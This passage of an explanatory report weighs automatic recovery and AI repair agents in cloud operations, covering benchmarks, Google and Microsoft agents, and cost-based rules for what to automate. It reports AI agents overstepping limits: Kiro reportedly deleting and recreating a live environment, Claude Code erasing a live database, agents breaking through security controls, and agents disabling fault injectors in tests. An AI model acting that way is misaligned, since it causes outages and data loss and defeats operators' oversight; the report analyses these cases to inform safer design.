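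| Machines keep switching between healthy and unhealthy | AWS's health checks and the gaming platform | Pause automatic removal |
| Healthy machines fail soon after receiving work from others | Microsoft's e-mail servers | Stop moving work and turn away the excess |
| The same repair keeps running without effect | AWS's lease renewals | Pause the repair and check what it depends on |

These signs don't prove that automatic recovery is making the failure worse. A machine with a loose cable may also switch between healthy and unhealthy, and in that case the software should remove it. The operator can test a few of the removed machines by another route. If they work, the health checks are probably wrong, and pausing the removals is safer.

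**Shedding load** means deliberately refusing or slowing some requests so that the system can finish others. Huang and colleagues found it in over 55% of the incidents they collected. It is hard to do during an outage because it makes things worse for some customers at first. A small cut may also achieve nothing. In the retry storm, reducing new requests from 30 a second to 20 would still leave a load of at least 40 on a server that can process 35.

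Pausing automation stops further harm but leaves ordinary faults without automatic repair. AWS ran its load balancers without automatic failover for more than four and a half hours and switched it back on shortly after EC2 recovered. AWS also disabled the DNS Planner and Enactor worldwide until it had fixed the defect. A team should therefore know beforehand how to pause each kind of repair separately, and who will watch for the failures that repair normally handles.

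Restarting in stages gives each group of machines a chance to recover before it takes a full load. *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026) records that during its outage Microsoft isolated some of its servers, restarted components and let traffic back in to see whether they remained stable. It later brought servers back in batches, starting with Asia Pacific and then Europe. AWS took almost two and a half hours to relax its limits on EC2 requests.

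The order of these steps matters. A server that restarts before operators reduce the load may fail again immediately. Operators may also need to pause automation before they restart anything, because it may otherwise remove the new machines for being slow to start.

Engineers can look for some of these dangers before a failure. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing formulas, simulations and emulated services to predict when a service is vulnerable. Farahbakhsh and colleagues simulated the gaming platform's cluster manager 1,000 times in about three minutes and found a risk of endless switching. Such models contain only the interactions that somebody thought to include. Few designers would have modelled temperature, for example, but it played a part in one incident that the team cites. An overheated server went to sleep, a load balancer mistook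 it for idle and sent it more work, and the server overheated again.

After the October outage, AWS also promised to cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover, and to test the server manager's recovery process.

### The failures that automation absorbs

Outage reports are a poor basis for deciding whether automatic recovery is worthwhile, because companies write them when it fails and usually publish nothing when a standby database takes over in a minute at 3 a.m. Going back to manual updates was never a serious alternative for services such as DynamoDB. AWS says these services keep hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, and that automation has to update them frequently to add capacity and deal with broken hardware.

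If the primary of the Google advertising database moves twice a week, it needs about 100 failovers a year. Doing each in 30 seconds instead of 30 minutes saves about 49 hours a year. Automation would have to cause two day-long outages like GitHub's every year to cancel that saving. The comparison favours automation even with the fastest manual time. However, it treats all hours as equal, and a day without service can do far more damage than the same number of hours in short interruptions, especially if customers lose data or a hospital loses access to its records.

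People also set off many of these failures. Huang and colleagues attribute about 45% of the triggers they found to engineers' errors, including bad configurations and undiscovered bugs. Replacing automatic repair with manual work would remove some sustaining effects, but it would also give tired engineers more chances to make mistakes.

A company can get better evidence than outage reports provide by recording every automatic repair, including those nobody noticed, and whether it cleared the fault, changed nothing or made the failure worse. After 300 failovers without harm, a team can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 100 does harm. But most of those 300 will have involved a single broken machine on an ordinary day, so they are weak evidence of what the same software will do when a third of the machines appear to fail at once.

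## Judging AI agents as repairers

A database failover does the same thing every time, so a record of harmless failovers is some evidence that the next one will be harmless. An AI repair agent may choose a different repair each time, and it has a much shorter record. Most of the published research is about agents that advise people.

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, sorted 22 systems built on language models by what they had done in tests, not by what their makers intended. Fourteen only gave advice, six could choose what to investigate but could not change anything, and only two could make changes. One, Nissist, carries out steps from troubleshooting guides, and 20 on-call engineers tried it on five incidents. The other, STRATUS, can undo its own repairs, but its makers had tested it only on benchmarks, which are standard sets of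 scored tasks.

Nobody had compared live services with and without either system to see whether it sped up recovery or did harm. In the wider literature, Zhao and colleagues found one such comparison, a 15-month test of Narya. Narya, an older program that does not use a language model, predicts failures and protects virtual machines before the failures happen. It can take only a few kinds of action, which makes it safer and its effects easier to measure.

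The 22 systems include neither Google's AI Operator nor a group of network repair agents that a Microsoft engineer described in 2026.

### Google's AI Operator

AI Operator is the first responder to some of Google's production alerts. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe its work in roughly these steps:

1. *Take the alert.* The agent starts from the alert and whatever context is available, such as a runbook or an anomaly that a monitoring tool has found.
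2. *Test hypotheses in parallel.* It reads logs, checks the state of production and inspects other programs that depend on the failing one. It can start further agents for deeper analysis. The on-call operator can follow its reasoning on a screen and redirect it at any step.
3. *Pick a repair.* Written "skills" tell the agent how to deal with particular problems.
4. *Get permission.* A person must accept critical repairs, and the agent makes minor ones alone. A separate system checks the action before it runs.
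5. *Wait and check.* After a set period, the agent looks at whether the alert has cleared.
6. *Try again or escalate.* If the alert is still active, the agent plans another repair. It hands over to a person when it cannot find the cause or when the case is outside its limits.

The fifth step relies on the alert being a good measure of health. If a restart hides the fault for an hour, the alert can clear, and the agent would then stop too early.

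Google publishes two measurements of how AI has changed its time to mitigate, both for tools that help people respond to incidents. One tool suggests a single likely cause and some ways to check it. In an A/B test comparing incidents with and without the tool, it cut the average time to mitigate by 10%. Detecting an improvement that small takes thousands of incidents, and Google is one of the few companies with that many.

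The other tool builds a dashboard for each incident, using more than a hundred automated checks written by product teams. Google reports a cut of about 44% for "supported incidents". The paper doesn't explain how Google made this comparison. Teams probably write checks for the failures they understand best, so the figure may not apply to other incidents.

These cuts would save about 6 and 26 minutes in an hour-long outage. They would save much less in the 3 a.m. database failure, where the operator understood the problem in 14 seconds and spent most of the time logging in, finding the runbook and checking the command. Help with diagnosis is most valuable in long, confusing outages, and an operator must still be awake to use it.

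Neither figure measures what AI Operator achieves alone. The paper reports that the agent has run on thousands of incidents, but doesn't give the number of autonomous repairs or their success or error rate. Google tests its agents every night on recent incidents, and counts a repair as correct only if it exactly matches the verified answer, including the program and version to roll back. If Google published those scores and the number of live repairs that failed or did harm, outsiders could judge the agents far better than they can from the number of incidents.

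### Autonomous repair in a cloud network

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) gives rates for repairs made without human approval. Malik works in Microsoft's Azure networking division and describes agents that look after routers, switches, load balancers and firewalls at "a major cloud provider".

Four agents share the work. An intake agent classifies the incident and decides whether the system should handle it. A planning agent chooses a repair and sets conditions for success and for giving up. An execution agent carries out the plan, and a verification agent checks the result, watches for the problem to return and reverses the repair if it failed. The plans come from playbooks that the team built by recording how engineers resolved similar incidents.

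Malik reports these results after several months of gradual deployment:

- The agents resolved more than 90% of incidents with well-understood causes.
- Resolution took minutes instead of hours.
- Fewer than 5% of cases involved a repair that nobody needed.
- No needless repair harmed customers in a way they could see.

The 90% applies only to the kinds of incident that the system accepts. If those were half of all incidents, the agents would resolve 45% of the total. The paper doesn't give the actual share, or any count of incidents or repairs. Without a count, the absence of visible harm is hard to interpret, because 30 harmless repairs would be much weaker evidence than 3,000. The time saving is also hard to interpret, because the "human" resolution time may include hours that a minor incident spent waiting for somebody to pick it up.

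Even so, the results are plausible for this kind of work. Large networks have spare paths, and the agents check for sufficient redundancy and save a device's settings before they work on it, so a needless repair does little harm. Malik acknowledges that rare and new failures still need people, and that incidents involving both the network and other systems remain a problem. The study shows that one team trusts agents with routine network repairs, but outsiders can't check the rates or apply them to, say, a database that holds the only copy of its data.

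### What the benchmarks measure

Benchmarks publish agents' failures as well as their successes. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested only written answers. In the other tests below, agents worked on a running system. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used an existing benchmark, AIOpsLab. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) and *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) each introduced a new one.

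| Benchmark | Tested by | Task | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudIR-Bench | Tran and colleagues | Read a short description of a real incident (950 reports) and write its cause and repair | The answer resembles the engineers' own. People also judged a sample | In the sample, 26% of causes and 26% of repairs were correct |
| AIOpsLab | Yang and colleagues | 86 tasks: 32 to detect a fault, 28 to locate it, 13 to explain it, 13 to repair it | For repairs, every service is running afterwards | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 77% of repairs, 15% of explanations, 57% overall |
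| SREGym | Clark and colleagues | Diagnose and repair 90 problems | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | 40% to 79% of repairs, depending on the agent |
| SRE-Marathon | Tian and colleagues | Look after a service while about 60 faults arrive in an hour | The agent repairs the fault while it is still active | At most 2.4% of faults repaired |
| Incident-Arena | Fu and colleagues | Repair 20 faults in realistic applications | The service stays healthy under traffic, the repair lasts, and nothing off-limits has changed | GPT-6 Astra 59%, Claude Opus 5.5 54%, Claude Fable 5.1 44% |

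These scores cannot be used to rank the models. Sonnet 4.5 is older than GPT-6 Astra but scored higher because it took an easier test. Its 77% comes from ten successes in 13 repair tasks, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 46% to 95%.

CloudIR-Bench provides the least evidence about current agents. People judged a sample from three older models, and the newest model in the study was GPT-5.2. The models also couldn't look at logs or measurements. In one case, a change to a load balancer had stopped customers from attaching files. The model blamed an unspecified "backend service, API, or database", which is about as much as anyone could infer from the description. Its answer still earned a high similarity score because it repeated phrases about file uploads. A team that selects an agent by such scores may get one that is good at restating the symptoms.

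Counting the best of several attempts can also overstate an agent's ability. Yang and colleagues report that their system, built on a small open model, solved 66% of the AIOpsLab tasks in at least one of five attempts but averaged 39% on single attempts. The lower figure matters in a real outage, because a failed repair changes the system and the next attempt cannot start from the same point.

#### Weak tests of a repair

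ITBench, another well-known benchmark, counts a repair as successful if the alert clears. Clark and colleagues point out that a script that keeps restarting programs could therefore pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without fixing anything. ITBench-AA, a separate test of diagnosis, has 59 recorded cases. When Artificial Analysis and IBM Research announced it, they reported that leading models scored below 50%.

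The MicroRemed benchmark starts a real application made of many small services, injects a fault and gives a language model a report of the failure. The model writes a repair script, and the benchmark runs it and checks whether the service has recovered (*E2E-REME*, 2026). The original paper, *MicroRemed* (2025), offers two ways to use a model. In one, ThinkRemed, the model can inspect the running system and revise its plan. Clark and colleagues object that all the faults come from a tool that produces symptoms, such as lost network packets, so the only true repair is to stop the tool. They prefer to plant a defect that an agent can find and correct, such as a wrong port number.

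#### Why correct repairs still failed

Incident-Arena has the strictest check and the newest models. After an agent finishes, the benchmark keeps sending traffic for three minutes, then restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again.

Agents typically took their first correct action 3.3 minutes into the hour they had. In 55% of the runs with usable records, they made every change in the reference solution, but 41% of those runs still failed. The two main reasons were about equally common. Some agents stopped while the service was still unhealthy, for example because a queue had not drained or the fault had left duplicate records behind. Others broke a safety rule, often by continuing to adjust settings after the fix was in place. In one group of runs, agents corrected a limit on database connections and then raised it too far.

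The success rate was 39% at the lowest reasoning setting and 44% at the highest, a difference within the margin of error, while the cost per run more than doubled. This suggests that teams would gain more from an independent check on whether the service has recovered than from longer reasoning by the same agent.

Agents in SREGym also showed that diagnosis and repair are partly separate skills. Their repairs succeeded 68% to 89% of the time when the diagnosis was right and 22% to 62% of the time when it was wrong. Repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis worked either because a standard remedy fitted the symptom or because the agent kept watching and tried something else. Repeated attempts can help, but they are dangerous if one of them deletes something.

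#### Speed and the time margin

In SREGym, the average time to mitigate ranged from about 6 to 22 minutes, counting runs that hit the 30-minute limit as 30 minutes. The fastest agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, would have about 11 minutes to spare in Google's 17-minute example, compared with 2 minutes for the operator who needs 15. But it repaired only 64% of the problems, so a person would still have to fix more than a third of them, with less time left. It is also far too slow for a 99.999% target, which allows the same kind of service about 100 seconds.

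SRE-Marathon tests AI agents on overlapping faults. On average, about six faults were active at once, and each lasted 4 to 12 minutes before the benchmark removed it. The agents woke every two minutes. They often grouped alerts correctly and sometimes found the cause, but hardly ever finished a repair in time. A fixed set of rules with no language model ranked second of the ten methods.

Tian and colleagues also compared the service users received with that in a run where nobody intervened. In 7 of 19 combinations of method and model, service was worse than with no action, in one case by half. In the other 12 it was better, by up to 23%. The test deliberately includes more faults than a normal hour would bring, and the team used cheap models on a budget of under $8 a run, so stronger agents may do better. The results are still a reason for caution in large outages, when many things do fail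 together.

These percentages don't show whether a person would do better. Fu and colleagues cite one comparison, DBA-Bench, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93% of the problems and the best automated method safely repaired 18%.

### What a test with injected faults cannot show

Testers who inject faults know the right answer, can repeat the test with another agent, and can create dangerous failures without harming customers. But a high score leaves several things unknown.

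An AI repair agent should be judged partly on how it handles faults that nobody thought to inject. Most of the 90 problems in the SREGym benchmark resemble those in older benchmarks, but 13 are of new kinds. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, both diagnosed and repaired 61% of the problems taken from older benchmarks, but only 28% of the new ones. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because the same agent scored 49% on the new problems when the testers added unrelated disturbances, which should have made them harder.

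In one new problem, a disk occasionally failed to return data. The agents blamed the application, and none examined the disk. Other problems reproduced metastable failures. In one, a 50-millisecond time-out, 30 retries and a moment of processor stress together set off a retry storm. No agent identified both of the conditions that kept such failures going, and an operator would need to know both to end one safely.

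Most benchmarks don't measure how often an agent repairs something that isn't broken, because every case they include contains a fault. Suppose a live service produces 1,000 alerts and only 100 are real faults. An agent that repairs 60% of the real faults and acts on 5% of the false alarms makes 60 useful repairs and 45 needless ones. The agent would score 60% on a benchmark made up entirely of real faults, which would not measure its needless repairs. Of 13 benchmarks that Fu and colleagues compared, including their own, only one fully includes cases where the right answer is to change nothing.

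**What happens at full scale** The largest application in Incident-Arena has 47 running parts, while a cloud provider has millions. Test systems also rarely include other repair software that may react to the agent's actions, as the cluster manager and overloaded servers reacted to each other at the gaming platform.

To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of an AI agent's repairs is catastrophic, a team needs about 3,000 independent repairs without a catastrophe. Incident-Arena had 3,000 runs, but they repeated the same 20 problems, so they are much weaker evidence than 3,000 independent repairs.

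Agents may also behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested. In some earlier benchmarks, the agent could find the program that caused the fault and switch it off.

Zhao and colleagues therefore treat tests with injected faults as evidence of which agent is more accurate, but accept only a controlled comparison on a live service as evidence that an agent improves recovery. Until companies publish such comparisons, outsiders have to rely on accounts of live incidents, which can conflict.

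### The Cost Explorer dispute

In December 2025 a fault interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. On 20 February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. In a published reply, Amazon blamed user error.

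| | The Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | A misconfigured role gave an engineer broader permissions than expected |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Extent | A system that customers use | One service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Other incidents | A second outage, involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |

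Both sides agree that an interruption happened, that AI tools were involved, and that the permissions were too broad. An Amazon spokesperson told Reuters that the affected region was one of two in mainland China. Amazon calls the involvement of AI a coincidence, and its published statement doesn't address whether Kiro deleted the environment. If the 13-hour figure is right, the outage exceeded the downtime that a 99.9% availability target allows in a year, but no computing, storage or database service failed.

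According to the Financial Times, Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and the engineers didn't need a second person's approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

If the newspaper's sources are right, the agent made a bad choice and nothing stopped it, whereas if Amazon is right, anyone with that role could have done the same damage by hand. A narrower role would have prevented the outage in either case, so a team can restrict its own agents without first settling the dispute.

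Amazon's argument that any developer tool could have caused the same problem is true but incomplete. Companies give engineers broad permissions partly because an experienced person would hesitate before deleting a live environment to fix a fault. The same permissions are riskier for an agent if it may choose deletion as an ordinary option. Fu and colleagues cite a test in which coding agents with vague instructions exceeded their limits in 56% to 68% of runs. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it hasn't published the numbers needed to check.

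The company also points out that Kiro requests authorisation by default. This default protects a system only if the user leaves it on and reads the requests. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

#### Reports from March 2026

Amazon faced similar questions in March 2026, after outages of its shopping website and app. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that the company held a "deep dive" meeting about the outages. CNBC and the Financial Times saw internal documents that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, somebody removed that reference before the meeting. Amazon says that the meeting was a regular weekly one, that only one of the incidents involved AI,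 and that AI did not cause it.

These incidents involve changes to software, so they provide little evidence of how well agents repair failures. They matter to repair teams mainly because more changes may mean more failures to handle.

Nolan also describes a case in which the facts are undisputed. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code to update a website. Because of a set-up mistake on his new laptop, the automation could not tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. It erased the live system, including a database with years of course material. Grigorev wrote that he had relied too much on the agent and had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion by letting it both plan and carry out the changes. He recovered the data with help from AWS support.

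## Deciding which repairs to automate

A team can decide separately whether to automate each repair by comparing the harm from waiting for a person with the harm from a mistake. For example, it can let software restart a server without also letting it delete a database.

### The case for autonomous recovery

Some failures leave too little time for a person to respond. A service with a 99.999% target, built like Google's example, has about 100 seconds to recover from each outage, and parts of a power grid have far less. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue for limits on AI in critical infrastructure but accept full automation for balancing electrical load within milliseconds and for stopping a fault from cascading, as long as the system has built-in safeguards.

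Faults can also be too frequent for people to handle by hand. Suppose a cluster has 4,000 hardware faults a year, which fits Google's description of thousands. That is an average of one every 2 hours 11 minutes. Most need far less work than a serious outage, but somebody would have to be on duty round the clock to deal with them.

Software changes faster than it used to, which gives it more chances to break. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to the company's *Claude on call*. Google attributes about 70% of its outages to changes. If failures rose in proportion to code, a team that used to have one change-related outage a month would have about two a week. The real increase may be smaller, because AI can also test and review changes. Anthropic also sells the model behind the figure, so it has an interest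 in reporting a large one.

People who answer pages at night are also tired. Dawson and Reid found in 1997 that after 17 hours awake, volunteers did as badly on a hand-eye coordination test as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the drink-driving limit in many countries. Google tries to keep on-call duty to a quarter of each engineer's time to prevent burnout, according to LeadDev's *Orchestrate a team of agents to reduce on-call burden* (2026). Keeping one engineer on call at all times therefore takes at least four engineers, and keeping a backup on call takes four more. If software handled the routine failures, these engineers could sleep through most nights.

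### The case against it

A fast repair does harm if the diagnosis is wrong. In a simulated test, a language model that had to act on every fault chose a repair that failed or made things worse 21% of the time, and a fixed runbook did so 18% of the time (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*).

Copies of the same agent tend to make the same mistake because they share a model and a set of instructions. If 50 copies each look after one service, a faulty measurement that reaches all of them can set off 50 wrong repairs within a minute. Fifty human operators would misread a confusing alert in different ways and on different days.

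When automation fails, an operator takes over a system that the software has already changed. The operator, who may be out of practice, has to separate the effects of the original fault from those of the attempted repairs.

Sharma and Pursiainen warn that autonomous systems also blur responsibility among designers, operators and owners. *Regulating AI Agents* calls this the "many hands" problem, in which one company trains the model, another builds the agent and a third runs it, and none of them has all the information. The Financial Times' sources attributed the Cost Explorer outage to a bad choice by an agent, while Amazon attributed it to user error.

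Wrong diagnoses and identical errors hardly matter where a mistake does little harm, so they are reasons against automating particular repairs more than against automation in general. Difficulty taking over from the software and unclear responsibility remain problems even when the software is usually right.

### Agents as first responders

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that alert thresholds, runbooks and rotas all exist to ration human attention. Teams set thresholds high to avoid waking engineers. An agent's attention is much less scarce, so a team could run thousands of checks where it now runs fifty, and catch a 3% slowdown before it grows into an outage. The agent would investigate every alert, close the false alarms and fix what it could. It would page a person only for something new, with the evidence already assembled. Tane has started a company that sells this kind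 of product.

Tane's proposal leaves people with more to do than its title suggests. He wants each investigation to end in a pull request, a proposed code change for a colleague to review, and he describes the engineer's job as "to say yes or no". His diagram also shows automation applying some fixes directly, but he does not specify which ones. If a fix needs approval at 3 a.m., the outage lasts until an engineer wakes up, and that engineer may approve it out of habit.

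Anthropic runs something close to Tane's design for failures in the system that tests and builds its code. An agent investigates each incident. Half of its first analyses arrive within 14 minutes, and the fastest have identified the cause within four. Its most common fix is a pull request that the on-call operator reviews and merges. A separate agent, with an engineer's permissions, can turn new features up or down by itself. Test and build failures mostly delay Anthropic's own engineers, so 14 minutes is acceptable. In Google's example of a customer-facing service with a limit of 17 minutes per outage, a 14-minute analysis would leave three minutes for the rest of the response.

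Hochstein, who writes about software failures, replied to Tane a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He treats a repair agent as a control system. By Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics, a controller must be more complex to handle a wider range of situations. Agents are complex enough to handle a great many, but that complexity also makes their behaviour hard for people to predict.

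Hochstein expects agents to fix many incidents. To do so, they will need permission to change live systems without asking first. Eventually they will face a failure they can't fix, and instead of paging somebody they will attempt a repair and make it worse. The people who join the response later will have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since, possibly while the agents are still making changes.

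Hochstein's main evidence is the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, in which agents broke through security controls to pursue their task, something no reasonable colleague would do. The incident shows that agents can behave in ways their owners did not expect, but those agents were doing hacking exercises, not repairs. Hochstein's scenario is a prediction, and he does not estimate how often it will happen.

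Both think agents can handle much of today's on-call work, but that there will be some failures they can't fix, which people should handle. They disagree about whether an agent will detect in time that it can't fix a failure. The benchmark results support Hochstein's view. The SREGym agents that mistook a disk fault for an application fault had no sign that the problem was new. A team can allow for this by paging a person whenever the first repair fails, whether or not the agent asks for help.

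Tane suggests a low-effort trial. A team picks its noisiest alert, gives an agent read-only access, and for two weeks counts how often the engineers reach a conclusion that the agent didn't. Because a noisy alert produces mostly false alarms, the trial would show whether the agent can close those, but very little about how it handles rare failures. In slides for a conference of reliability engineers, Papapanagiotou (2025) recommended keeping agents read-only by default and requiring a preview, a reason and a person's confirmation for every change. Papapanagiotou also set a target of at least 70% helpful answers, which is reasonable for advice but would be alarmingly low for repairs.

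### A decision rule

A team can compare the machine and the person by estimating what each would lose on an average failure:

**expected loss = cost per minute × minutes of outage + chance of a wrong repair × damage from a wrong repair**

It should automate a repair if the expected loss is lower for the machine.

Suppose an outage costs $1,000 a minute, and a machine can fix it in 1 minute while a person needs 25. Automation then saves $24,000 each time it works. If a wrong repair does $2 million of damage, automation saves money overall only if the machine makes fewer than 1.2 wrong repairs per 100 correct ones (24,000 ÷ 2,000,000). If limits on what the machine can do hold the damage to $50,000, the threshold rises to 48 wrong repairs per 100 correct ones.

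These thresholds hold only if the person never makes a costly error. If the person also did $2 million of damage in 1% of cases, the machine's threshold would rise from 1.2% to 2.2%. The damage figure also has to include the cost of the longer outage, because someone still has to find the right repair after a wrong one. If the $50,000 leaves out another 25 minutes of outage at $1,000 per minute, the real damage is $75,000 and the threshold falls to 32%.

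Limiting the damage a wrong repair can do makes automation much easier to justify, because a team can then accept a higher error rate, which takes less evidence to establish. A team needs about 250 independent repairs without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1.2%, but only five to be equally confident that it is below 48%. A small company might wait years for 250 failures of one kind, so limiting the damage is usually more practical than trying to prove that the software is accurate.

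The rule also applies to human approval, where the machine proposes a repair and a person checks it. The table below assumes that the machine is wrong 2% of the time and that the check takes 10 minutes, including the time the person needs to wake up. It ignores the small extra delay when the person rejects a repair.

| Arrangement | Expected loss if a mistake costs $2 million | Expected loss if it costs $50,000 |
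|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Machine alone | $41,000 | $2,000 |
| Human approval, catching half the mistakes | $30,000 | $10,500 |
| Human approval, catching nine in ten | $14,000 | $10,100 |

When mistakes do little harm, having a person approve each repair isn't worth the reviewer's time. When mistakes do serious harm, approval is the best arrangement if the reviewer is careful, but a careless reviewer makes it worse than having the person do the whole job. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts caught only about half of the threats it had wrongly cleared. The trial tested phishing reports rather than repairs, but a team should still measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes before relying on approval to make an inaccurate agent safe.

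### Where averages fail

Expected loss is an average over many repairs, so it suits a company that makes thousands of cheap ones, but it can be a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose automating a repair saves $24,000 each time but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $100 million loss. The expected damage is $10,000 per repair, less than the saving, so automation has the lower expected loss. But a company that makes 1,000 such repairs a year has almost a one in ten chance of the disaster each year, and the disaster would bankrupt it if it had only $50 million. The company also can't easily check the odds, because it would need about 30,000 repairs without a disaster to be 95% confident that they are no worse than 1 in 10,000.

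Averages also don't show whether mistakes happen separately or together. For example, an event might affect 50 services at once, with each repair having a 1% chance of being wrong and each wrong repair costing $100,000. Fifty people working independently would make more than three mistakes in only about one such event in 600. Fifty identical agents that are either all right or all wrong would make 50 mistakes, and lose $5 million, in one event in 100. The average loss per event is $50,000 in both cases, but the agents' mistakes are worse in practice because services that fail together can't take over each other's work.

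The rule is also hard to apply to irreversible harm because it requires a dollar value for the loss. Nobody can precisely estimate the value of the only copy of a hospital's records, and raising the estimate from $2 million to $20 million lowers the acceptable error rate in the example from 1.2% to 0.12%. A team does better to first rule out automating any repair whose worst outcome it could neither survive nor undo, then use expected loss to decide on the rest.

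### Waiting, gathering evidence and escalating

Dai and colleagues expand the choice beyond whether a machine or a person acts. At each step, the software can carry out a repair, wait for more evidence, pass the case to a person, or deliberately do nothing.

One approach treats the problem as a constrained Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which software chooses a series of actions to maximize its total reward while keeping another quantity within a limit. The reward is 1 for ending the incident, 0 for a partial repair or for passing the incident on, and negative for a repair that fails or makes things worse. The constraint is a limit on wrong repairs, which the operators set.

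The reward makes asking for help worthwhile when a repair is too likely to fail. Suppose a successful repair scores 1, a wrong repair scores −3, and passing the case on scores 0. A repair with a 70% chance of success would score 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average, so the software should pass the case on. It should attempt the repair only if the chance of success is above 75%.

Before choosing, the software scores each possible repair in three ways:

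- *Blast radius* is an estimate of how many services the repair would disturb. It comes from a map of which services depend on which.
- *Reversibility* is the chance of undoing the repair within a set time, judging by records of past rollbacks.
- *Uncertainty* is how much five separately trained prediction programs disagree about the outcome.

Each score has its own limit, and a repair that fails any one of them is ruled out, however good its other scores are. In one of the paper's examples, restarting a database and clearing a cache each have a 70% chance of success, so a success score alone would not distinguish them. But the restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, while clearing the cache has a blast radius of 0.10 and a reversibility of 0.98.

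In another example, a broken network connection cuts off a payment service. The runbook recommends a restart, which could corrupt payments in progress and affect six other services. The restart exceeds the limit for irreversibility, so the software rejects it and drains the existing connections instead, which ends the incident in 52 seconds.

The team tested the method on a model application for booking railway tickets, with 41 services and 11 kinds of fault. The method made wrong repairs in 11.2% of cases, which was above its 10% limit but below the runbook's 18.3%. It ended 78.6% of incidents, compared with 76.1% for the runbook.

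Much of the improvement came from handing difficult cases to people. The method passed on 36.5% of cases, and the team counted an incident as a success if a person then fixed it. If the 11.2% wrong-repair rate is a share of all cases, as the formula suggests, then roughly 18% of the repairs the software made itself were wrong, about the same as for the runbook. It is fairer to compare the method with others that passed on about 34% of cases. Those made wrong repairs 13.8% to 14.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for this one, so the separate limits seem to help.

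The test injected one fault at a time and ran each repair on an isolated copy of the application, so it could not show repairs interfering with each other. Another concern is that the method sends operators fewer cases as their workload rises. At a load of 0.8 on the paper's scale, it passed on only 2.8%. This protects their attention on an ordinary busy day, but operators are busiest in a large outage, so the software would act alone almost every time just when its mistakes could do the most damage. A team could adopt the extra choices and the separate limits while keeping the rule that risky repairs always go to a person.

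### Four repairs

Sharma and Pursiainen match the type of oversight to the type of task. They would use full automation for split-second stabilisation, human supervision for steady running and predictive maintenance, and human approval for restoring or reconfiguring a service. In a crisis, people would set goals and limits for the AI. However, the consequences of a particular repair are a better guide than the type of task. Requiring approval for restoration makes sense on a power grid, where switching a line back on could kill somebody working on it, but in cloud services it would rule out the automatic database failovers that companies have relied on for years.

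| Repair | Benefit of speed | Likely harm from a mistake | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one server | Small, but it adds up | One copy of a program is away for a minute | Automate |
| Move traffic out of a region | Large | Other regions become overloaded | Automate if software has confirmed that they have room |
| Promote a standby database | Large | Lost or conflicting data | Automate if the standby has all the data |
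| Delete and rebuild an environment | Small compared with the rebuilding time | A long outage or permanent loss of data | Require human approval |

**Restarting one server.** In Google's imaginary Shakespeare service, 37 copies of a program share the work. If a total outage costs $1,000 a minute, one faulty copy costs about $27 a minute, so software that responds 24 minutes sooner than a person saves about $650. A needless restart does almost no harm because the other copies have spare capacity, so the software could be wrong quite often and still be worth using. This reasoning doesn't hold if the server has unfinished work that a restart would destroy. It also doesn't hold if a large share of the copies seem to fail at once, because the fault may be in the health check, and a person should look before the software restarts them all.

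Moving traffic out of a region can be safe at night and dangerous at midday. Suppose three regions can each handle 100,000 requests a second. At night each receives 40,000, so if one closes, the other two receive 60,000 each. At the midday peak each receives 70,000, so closing one would raise the other two to 105,000 each and overload both. Software can do this calculation instantly, and should refuse the move or shift only part of the traffic if the other regions don't have room. Moving traffic back is usually easy, but an overload may continue after the extra traffic has gone, so being able to reverse the move offers less protection than it seems to.

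If a standby database receives every write before the primary confirms it, promoting the standby loses no data, and there is little reason to wait for a person. If the standby lags behind, as GitHub's distant copies did, it is better to wait, because a needless promotion can leave two databases with conflicting data. If downtime costs $1,000 a minute, a one-minute pause costs $1,000, and it would have outlasted GitHub's 43-second network break. If the connection is still down after the pause, an on-call operator should weigh the missing data against a longer outage.

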